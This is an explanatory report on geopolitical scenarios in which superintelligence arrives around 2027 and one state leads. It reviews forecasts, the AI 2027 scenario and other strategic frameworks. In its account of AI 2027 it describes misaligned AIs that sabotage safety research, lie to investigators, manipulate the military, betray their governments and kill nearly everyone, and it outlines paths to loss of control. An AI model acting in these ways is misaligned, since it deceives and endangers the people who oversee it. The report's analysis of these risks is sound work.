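# Strategic scenarios if superintelligence arrives around 2027 and one state is far ahead

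## What the supposition says and where the date 2027 comes from

Companies in the United States and China are trying to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at almost every kind of mental work. Strategists and AI researchers have asked what the great powers would do if one country succeeded around 2027, well before its main rival. In this scenario, the *leading state* is the country ahead in AI, and the *trailing state* is its main rival. Most writers treat the United States as the leading state and China as the trailing state, but the scenario doesn't require this.

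The supposition makes three claims: that superintelligence will arrive, that it will arrive around 2027, and that one state will then be far ahead of the other. Any of these could be false. AI could become superhuman at programming and mathematics but stay mediocre at everything else, in which case neither state would have superintelligence. Superintelligence could arrive in 2035, after a decade of change in weapons, governments and chip factories. Or both countries could develop it in 2027, a few weeks apart. To use invented numbers, if superintelligence had a 40 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and there were a 50 per cent chance that one state would then be far ahead, the whole supposition would have a 20 per cent chance of being true.

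### The terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. One such system could do the work of both a competent accountant and a competent patent lawyer. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. For example, a superintelligent system could do a decade of a top physics department's work in a month and be just as good at military planning. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that it might be "as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice".

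An *intelligence explosion* is rapid, accelerating progress that occurs because AI does the research that improves AI. Suppose a laboratory's AI takes twelve months to build a successor, and each successor builds the next in half the time. The generations would take twelve months, six months, three months and so on, and any number of them would fit within two years.

The other terms come from nuclear strategy and matter here because some analysts fear that a large lead in AI could upset the nuclear balance. *Deterrence* means keeping a rival from acting by threatening harm that outweighs the gain, as the United States did when it promised nuclear retaliation for a Soviet attack on Western Europe. Nuclear deterrence rests on a *secure second strike*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing any first strike. A missile submarine hidden at sea can retaliate even if the attacker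 has destroyed every base at home. *Crisis stability* means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Two states with hidden submarines have this stability, but they would lose it if they relied instead on bombers parked at known airfields, because whoever attacked first could destroy the other's force on the ground.

In a *preventive attack*, a state uses force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before Iraq had a nuclear weapon. In a *pre-emptive attack*, a state strikes because it believes its rival is about to attack. The standard example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, though historians still argue about what Egypt intended. A state that fears its rival's superintelligence has a motive for preventive attack even if the rival plans no attack.

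### How 2027 became the date

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He estimated that bigger computers were roughly tripling the computation behind the best models each year and that better algorithms were contributing about as much again, so "effective compute" was growing roughly tenfold a year. Extending these trends, he called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI would do the job of an AI researcher. His 2027 date was for AGI, and he expected the intelligence explosion and superintelligence to follow. Rendall and colleagues count him among the writers who argue that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world, which is why his technical forecast matters for strategy.

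Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, gave a similar date, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make that prediction specific enough to check, and judged it unlikely to come true.

The best-known source of the date is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025. In it, AI goes during 2027 from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The story depends on what *AI 2027* calls the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as in a week and a half without it. The multiplier excludes gains from bigger computers, which account for about half of all AI progress. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3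 in January 2027, and it keeps rising as each AI helps to build the next.

In their account, the explosion eventually slows. If human researchers would have reached diminishing returns after five to ten years, researchers working 100 times as fast would reach them after 18 to 37 days. They also claimed little precision. Their forecast to the end of 2026 mostly extended existing trends in a straight line. After that, they thought the pace could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

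In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Many readers had taken the title for a central estimate. For example, suppose a forecaster gives 5 per cent to the years before 2027, 20 per cent to 2027, 15 to 2028, 12 to 2029, and spreads the remaining 48 thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance does not pass one half until 2029. Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, had told readers from the start, in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028, that others on the team had later medians, and that readers might treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

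### The revisions

Since then the forecasters have revised their dates several times, and the milestone they forecast has also changed. Press coverage tends to treat the different milestones as one, though the last could come years after the first.

| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software |
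| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks |

The forecast dates moved later during 2025. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation had moved to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). Kokotajlo attributed the change to better forecasting models and slightly slower progress than he had expected.

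The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind the scenario, then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's to mid-2030. One reason was that the length of programming task AI can finish, measured by the time a skilled human needs, was growing faster. Kokotajlo now estimated that it doubled every four months instead of every five and a half. He also cut the task length he thought an automated coder must handle from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. This second change was a judgement call, and with steady four-month doublings it alone brings the date forward by about six months. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the original timeline and was always more cautious, moved only from 2032 to 2031.

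The group also checked the scenario against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 per cent, and calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if the pace held at 75 per cent. Some events in the scenario had not happened. For example, they saw no sign that Beijing had merged China's AI companies into one national effort.

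Their preferred method in that update started from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this gives a date in the spring of 2028, most of a year later than the pace-of-events method.

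The newest revision is much more abrupt and came from a single investigation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration tentatively attributed to AI assistance. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the figure drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

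Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

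They reached the new date partly because their own model had failed. They read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, and even the most aggressive version of the model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 per cent chance by November 2026. The model runs that match this figure have a median of February 2027, but that date deserves little weight because the model had just missed so badly. The simpler extrapolations, which range from July 2027 to the middle of 2028, are more informative.

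Other forecasters have changed their estimates less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent, though "not so far under". Older surveys gave much later dates. Rendall and colleagues report that 2,778 AI experts surveyed in 2023 gave even odds of AI outperforming humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. By 19 November 2026 the military's trade press was also covering the near date, with Croxton (2026) reporting in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts say superintelligence may come as soon as 2027.

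As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, does a growing share of their research and has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. FutureSearch reports that by April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic has said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is overall progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. But people still direct the work. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in September that Anthropic's own chart of research tasks showed zero at the highest level of automation.

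### The case against a near date

The best argument against superintelligence in 2027 is that although AI is speeding up AI research, that may not be enough to produce superintelligence so soon. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, observes that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, whereas people who expect a long wait mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything. They expect that step to depend on things that faster thinking can't produce, such as data from fields outside AI research. Researchers can test a new training method by running it and reading the score, but there is no such score for a naval campaign plan. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, similarly expects that within a few years models will be superhuman at engineering large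 computer clusters, and that this will make experiments far easier without making the models dramatically different in nature.

The usual reply is that the last step is itself a problem in AI research. Mowshowitz argues that once a company has a superhuman AI researcher, it can set that researcher to building better AI, and broader abilities follow quickly. Cotra estimates how strong the feedback must already be if AI has doubled overall progress. Training compute contributes to progress independently of better algorithms, so algorithmic progress must have more than doubled, perhaps speeding up two to three times. Algorithmic progress needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up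 the easy ones, which raises the figure to about ten. If a gain of that size compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

That chain of reasoning depends on the premise that AI caused the doubling, which Tadepalli disputes. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. He also finds the implied gains in labour hard to believe. Even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 per cent of headcount rather than go back to an older model, which Tadepalli converts to a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

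Tadepalli's doubts about the size of the present acceleration are reasonable, and outsiders cannot settle them while the evidence stays redacted. Neither side has much evidence about the last step, from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence, because no such researcher exists yet. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is therefore a serious possibility. Superintelligence in the same year is less likely, because that researcher would have to arrive early and then quickly succeed at something nobody has seen done.

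The two kinds of doubt have different consequences for strategy. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that each part of the superintelligence view combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed. If the sceptics are right only about speed, the great powers face the same problem in 2029 or 2032, with more time to prepare. If they are right that superhuman AI research does not lead to general superiority, the leading state has a powerful research tool, but its rival has much less to fear.

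## Published scenarios in which one state is far ahead

Several writers have imagined AGI or superintelligence arriving with one state ahead, and worked out what each side would do next. Some tell a single story month by month, and others sort the possible futures into types. The points to compare are the size of the lead, what the rival knows about it, what the rival does and how the scenario ends.

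### *AI 2027* up to the vote

The most detailed scenario is still *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. The leader is a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models are named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also fictional.

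In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. American export controls have left China with roughly 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, so the Chinese leader pools the country's AI research and sends most new chips to a guarded site beside the Tianwan nuclear power station. Party officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan, where most of America's AI chips come from. Chinese intelligence plans to steal OpenBrain's *weights*, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with enough chips can use to run the model. It will probably get only one attempt, because OpenBrain will tighten its security afterwards. China can steal Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model that it might be unable to steal.

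China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2. The attackers use an insider's administrator credentials to copy the three-terabyte file in parts from about 25 servers in under two hours. OpenBrain's monitoring system detects the transfer, and the White House quickly traces it to China. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has disconnected its main site from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

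The stolen model closes the gap only briefly, because China lacks the chips to improve it as fast as OpenBrain improves its own copy. By spring OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. In August DeepCent is two months behind, and AI makes algorithmic research 10 times faster in China and 25 times faster at OpenBrain. OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 in June to 25 in August, so its two-month lead amounts to between 20 and 50 months of research at the human pace.

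By then both governments are considering force. American officials wonder whether a six-month lead in cyberwarfare could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", and they ask the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres. They also plan to transfer computing power from other American companies to OpenBrain if the lead shrinks. In Beijing, some advisers want another theft, perhaps by getting people inside an American data centre. Others want action against Taiwan, where TSMC still makes more than 80 per cent of America's AI chips. China also proposes arms control, but American diplomats don't take up the offer.

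In AI 2027, a spy inside OpenBrain gives Beijing the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. The White House then has OpenBrain's staff wiretapped and catches the spy, the last one China has at the company.

In September OpenBrain finishes Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. It is also *misaligned*, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. Researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4 and the copies get better at some safety research, as if the model had been using part of its ability to spoil the work. In October a whistleblower leaks this circumstantial evidence to the *New York Times*, and the White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

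The story splits at the committee's vote on whether to stop using Agent-4. The worried researchers argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that an AI takeover is a serious possibility. Their opponents answer that the evidence proves nothing and that DeepCent is two months behind. They argue that if OpenBrain slows down, America will lose its lead unless it can sabotage the Chinese project, probably with physical strikes, or get a treaty at the last minute.

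### The two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's. By November, DeepCent is three months behind. The Chinese leader offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, because he understands that the United States may soon be able to overthrow his government and his experts have frightened him about misalignment. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President against stopping while winning, and the race continues.

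During 2028, Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both countries give their AIs special economic zones full of robot factories. In 2029, the two governments agree to end the arms race and replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want both nations to flourish, but the AIs have designed it to serve themselves. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

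In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the vote is 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share thoughts, questions the copies separately, and catches them telling contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December the American lead has gone. But the President has meanwhile persuaded the other American AI companies to merge their projects into OpenBrain, which gives it five times DeepCent's computing power.

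China foresees this outcome, so it wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a halt, a joint research project and an international inspectorate, but they reach no agreement because neither government trusts the technology for checking compliance and neither wants to look weak.

By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again. American cyberattacks and China's precautions against them are slowing Chinese research by 40 per cent. Safer-3 offers the President three strategies. He can hold back and let China overtake, make a deal, or race until America can crush China, accepting some risk of nuclear war. China is already making vague threats. The President chooses to race because he thinks China may not fight and, if it does, the two sides can probably settle before the war goes nuclear.

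OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April 2028 with Safer-4, and a deal with China's AI, DeepCent-2, follows in July. DeepCent-2 is misaligned and secretly offers to betray its own government in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while Beijing hears only about a generous peace treaty. Under the treaty, both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only a treaty-enforcing AI. If one side broke the agreement when the replacement was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight both its opponent and nearly a third of its own computing infrastructure. Around 2030, a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years ends Communist rule in China, and countries join a world government under obvious American control.

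| Date | Gap between OpenBrain and DeepCent |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | DeepCent about six months behind |
| February 2027 | China holds a stolen copy of OpenBrain's best model |
| August 2027 | Two months; research multipliers of 25 and 10 |
| November 2027, race ending | Three months |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | Roughly level, but OpenBrain has five times the computing power |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | OpenBrain ahead; multipliers of 200 and 150 |

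The two endings differ because in one of them OpenBrain regains control of its AI. China's choices make little difference. China considers war over Taiwan more than once but never starts one, and its offers to negotiate fail until its own AI betrays it. Even in the happier ending, China's leaders sign a deal without realizing that it amounts to surrender.

*Inference Magazine*'s review of the scenario calls how its leaders treat the strategic balance "extremely unrealistic". Nuclear powers have reason to fear anything that undermines deterrence, even when they are ahead, because a rival may act if it merely believes it is about to lose its deterrent. The reviewer therefore thinks that nobody in Washington would be jubilant and that both governments would want to verify each other's capabilities. The reviewer also doubts that better AI would give one country a *decisive strategic advantage*,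 which means enough superiority to impose its will on all others and keep that position.

The objection about leaders' behaviour is a good one, and it applies even more to China than to the United States. An American president might gamble that China would back down, since leaders have made such bets before. China's response in the race ending is harder to believe, because its nuclear-armed government thinks the United States may soon be able to overthrow it, yet does little except ask for a treaty.

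Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommended neither ending. In July 2026 the same group called for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The slowdown would stretch development that might otherwise take a single year over many years, perhaps a decade.

### Four phases, and how they blur

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, does without a plot. His report, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), came out in August and takes for granted that AGI is imminent or already exists. It then looks at the choices facing Washington and Beijing in four phases:

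1. Both states are pursuing AGI.
2. One state is on the cusp of it.
3. One state has it and the other does not.
4. Both states have it.

Several of the report's recommendations fit particular phases. Stokes says Washington needs a way to track computing power and other inputs to AGI while both states are still pursuing it. He also wants officials to rehearse a decision to block a Chinese AGI project, including when and how to act. The rehearsal would matter most when China was about to achieve AGI. If China did get AGI first, he thinks the United States should be ready to reverse engineer or steal it. He is less sure than the AI companies that there is a race to AGI. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

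CNAS warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody outside can observe it. Suppose an American lab's model passes an internal test for AGI in March, the lab tells the US government in May, and Chinese intelligence hears about it in July. From March to July, the United States alone has AGI, while Beijing believes both countries are still working towards it. A Chinese plan that begins when America is "on the cusp" would never begin, because Beijing would learn of the AGI only after that phase had passed. The people running the test might also argue for months about whether the model had passed.

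The phases also stop too early to cover superintelligence, because two states can both be in the last phase and still be very unequal. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027 and DeepCent is only about two months behind, so America has AGI to itself for a couple of months at most. The dangerous part of the story comes afterwards, when both countries have AGI but one is improving it much faster. CNAS also doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would first have to put it to uses that were worth the cost.

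### Eight worlds from three questions

In January 2026, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman published the essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in *Foreign Affairs*. They think that most confident advice about AI policy depends on unstated assumptions, which they turn into three questions. Will AI progress accelerate to superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", reaching limits for a while and staying uneven? Is it easy or hard to catch up after someone else's breakthrough? Is China racing to the frontier? Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

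Superintelligence arrives in four of them:

| World | Catching up | China | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race; Washington might need a new Manhattan Project |
| Two | Hard | Not racing | The United States stands alone at the top and can afford to slow down for safety |
| Three | Easy | Racing | Superintelligence spreads to many countries; defence and resilience matter more than containment |
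| Four | Easy | Not racing | The United States has a brief lead and must decide quickly what to do with it |

The other four worlds repeat these combinations with AI that stays bounded and jagged. For example, if catching up is hard and China is racing, the two countries enter a grinding competition over innovation, with high stakes but not the highest. No state has superintelligence in these four worlds, so they don't fit this report's premise.

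Catching up is easy when a state can succeed by *fast following*, which means copying, stealing or distilling what the leader has shown to be possible (distillation trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one). A state that also needs the leader's chips, data, energy supply and experienced engineers will find it hard to catch up. Sullivan and Feldman treat a lead that feeds itself, so that nobody can ever catch up, as an extreme case.

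The most important move comes just after one state develops superintelligence first. In worlds one and four, the United States might be the only one with superintelligence for a limited time, and it could try to stop everyone else from getting it. In world four, the essay also suggests using this time to strengthen American and allied defences and put safeguards in place against loss of control. An agreement with China to hold back would be fragile in world one, because each side would gain so much by breaking it. In world three, an agreement would still be hard to enforce, but it could be more viable because both governments would fear terrorists and rogue states getting the technology.

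Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that the three answers affect one another. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that catching up is hard, and a 50 per cent chance that China is not racing. If these were independent, world two, which requires all three, would have a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15 per cent. But Beijing would be much more likely to race if it saw that superintelligence was close and hard to copy. If that cut the chance of its holding back to 20 per cent, the probability of world two would fall to 6 per cent. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, so the American monopoly of world two may be the hardest of the four to keep.

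### The secret bid

A state that expects its rival to react badly has a reason to hide what it is doing. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, centres its scenarios on secrecy. It doesn't name the leading state, which could be any nuclear-armed country. It sorts the outcomes into dominance by one nation, a lasting balance and catastrophe.

Two of the stories end with the leading state dominant. In the first, it builds superintelligence in secret, and by the time other states find out, it can make whatever demands it likes. In the second, they find out early, but the leader placates them with token concessions and uses the extra months to finish building it. The essay cites the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme as a precedent, since foreign governments did not carry out inspections until two years after a defector revealed it. A few months might be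 enough for a project that was improving its own AI.

Four stories end in a balance:

- The nuclear powers put all advanced AI development in one inspected complex.
- They catch a secret project and force the leader to share control.
- The leader wins and then gives up its advantage voluntarily.
- Rivals keep sabotaging one another's bids for dominance until they can agree on a treaty. This is *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence.

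In the last scenario, a state tries to gain a decisive advantage in secret and very quickly. Its leadership presses researchers to cut corners on safety, and they produce a misaligned superintelligence that disempowers or kills everyone, including the people who ordered the project. The rival plays little part in this scenario, but fear of it causes the rush that leads to the disaster.

The essay's author puts rough probabilities on all this:

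| What the leading project attempts | Chance it attempts this | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if it does | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6, or about 17% |
| A balance among several powers | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4, or 25% |

The remaining 58 per cent is the chance of catastrophe. Attempts at dominance account for 2/3 × 3/4 = 50 percentage points of that, and attempts at a balance for only about 8. These are one person's guesses, with no model behind them, and the total depends heavily on the chance that an attempt at dominance avoids catastrophe. If that chance were one in two instead of one in four, the overall risk would drop from 58 to about 42 per cent. Trying for a balance would still be much safer.

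A commenter objected that the essay assumed a state could use superintelligence to dominate others before losing control of it. The author replied that loss of control was the most likely outcome, and that dominance would require two unlikely things together: a large secret lead and a way to control superintelligence. The clean victory in the first story is therefore an unusual case.

According to the essay, a state can hide a project more easily if it can restrict its researchers' movements and communications around the clock, which may favour countries that care less about personal freedom. But once AI does most of the work, only a few people need to know about the project.

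### When China is the one ahead

The published scenarios cover a Chinese lead in much less detail. In *AI 2027*, China never gets past rough equality. Sullivan and Feldman call a Chinese lead "equally important", but say only that Washington would have to manage and mitigate the harms.

*Infinite Potential*, from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, reports on a policy exercise using a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants debated how China could endanger the United States by reaching AGI first, and wanted their government to be able to judge quickly whether China had gained a durable advantage. The nature and consequences they expected of a first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered responses that could help American AI but weaken crisis stability.

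Americans who imagine their country behind consider theft and risky countermeasures, much as the Chinese officials in *AI 2027* do. This is some reason to think that a trailing state's behaviour depends more on its position than on its political system, but the evidence is weak because Americans wrote both the American and the Chinese roles. If China led, the United States would still have most of the advanced chips, at least at first, and the firms with the most experience of building such systems, so it might have a better chance of catching up than DeepCent has in the story.

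### Six paths

The scenarios follow six basic paths, and one scenario can follow several in turn. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* goes from threats of war to a negotiated settlement and ends in American dominance. The race ending looks like unopposed dominance until the AI turns on its owners. Several scenarios mention the possibility of an attack by the trailing state, but none follows one through to its end.

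Some of the assumptions conflict. A leading state that wants dominance before its rival can react has to move fast, which makes loss of control more likely. Slowing down to keep control gives the rival more time to catch up, negotiate or attack.

| Path | What happens | Assumptions that must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Unopposed dominance | The leading state gains a decisive strategic advantage and its rival gives way | The lead lasts long enough to turn into usable power; the leader controls its AI; the rival notices too late, or cannot or will not resist, even with nuclear weapons |
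| Attack by the trailing state | The rival uses force to stop the leader's project | The rival knows about the lead and expects it to become decisive; it can find and damage the right targets; it fears waiting more than retaliation |
| Nuclear brinkmanship | One or both states raise the risk of nuclear war to force a concession | Enough nuclear weapons would survive a first strike to make threats believable; the stakes seem worth the risk; each side expects the other to back down |
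| Negotiated settlement | The states agree to limit, share or jointly control advanced AI | Both prefer a deal to the race; the leader has a reason to stop while ahead; each can check compliance; neither can break out before the other responds |
| A lead that evaporates | The rival catches up before the leader has made lasting use of its advantage | Fast following works, or progress slows, or the leader pauses; the leader cannot or does not block its rival in time |
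| Loss of control by the leader | The leading state's AI escapes human control | The AI has goals its developers did not intend; it can evade or overpower its overseers; they miss or override the warning signs; nobody shuts it down in time |

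## How large the lead could be and how long it could last

All six paths depend on how far ahead the leading state is and how long it stays there. A country can be ahead in AI in at least four ways. It can have better *released models*, which outsiders can test, or better *unreleased models*, which only their developers have. It can have more *computing power*, meaning the chips that train and run AI. Or it can be ahead in *use*, with AI doing more of the work in its armed forces and economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the race into compute, models and applications. This section also separates released from unreleased models, because a government that wanted to dominate might release nothing.

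The same country need not lead in all four. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes a scenario in which the United States has the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems, while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A milder mismatch occurred in July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled a strong model, Kimi K3, but stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing power (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

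### The gap in models

Released models are the easiest to compare. The best *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese, while the best American models are closed. So analysts often use the gap between open and closed models as a rough measure of the gap between the countries.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day on which a public closed model scored as high on a combined index of tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, which Raschka rounds to about three months. The lag had been only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, and would have been 52 days on 23 October, when the company began selling access. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases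 a better open model, so the measurement date matters a good deal.

So does the choice of test. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on another scale. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that this put it ahead of three American flagship models on 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on 58. The gap in hacking ability is wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis published in October by the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

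Epoch AI calculated in May that open models had been four months behind in general ability, on average, since January. Its *Open-weight models* also lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the test questions are public and eight to ten where they are private. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably the better guide to performance on new tasks. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, reports a Stanford finding that the performance gap has almost closed. Three to nine months fairly summarises these estimates, and the upper half of that range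 seems more relevant to a military planner.

None of these figures covers unreleased models, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The real gap is the public gap plus the time the leader holds its models before release, minus the time the follower holds its own. Suppose the public gap is three months, American companies hold their best models for five months, and Chinese companies hold theirs for one. The real gap is then 3 + 5 − 1 = 7 months. If the Americans held theirs for two months and a Chinese laboratory held its best for six, the real gap would be 3 + 2 − 6 = −1 months, and China would be a month ahead even though public rankings showed it three months behind.

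### The gap in chips and in use

America's lead in computing power is much larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. These shares imply a ratio of about seven to one, which is also Wang's figure. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses nine to one, and Astral Codex Ten uses ten to one. The American share of new capacity rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the Epoch research, 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but they are weaker.

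Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Chinese and American models can be only a few months apart despite a sevenfold difference in chips because a Chinese company can still gather enough chips to train one good model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that even American companies spend only a fraction of their computing power on training their best models. The shortage hurts a Chinese company more when it wants to try many approaches at once or serve many customers, as Moonshot discovered.

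The lead in using AI is the hardest to assess, and China may be ahead in some areas. Rogelberg reports that China installs more industrial robots than the United States. The American think tank Brookings finds Chinese policymakers more interested in efficient models and wide adoption than in a race to AGI. America's four biggest cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, against Alibaba's $53 billion over three years, but buying capacity does not guarantee that it will be used.

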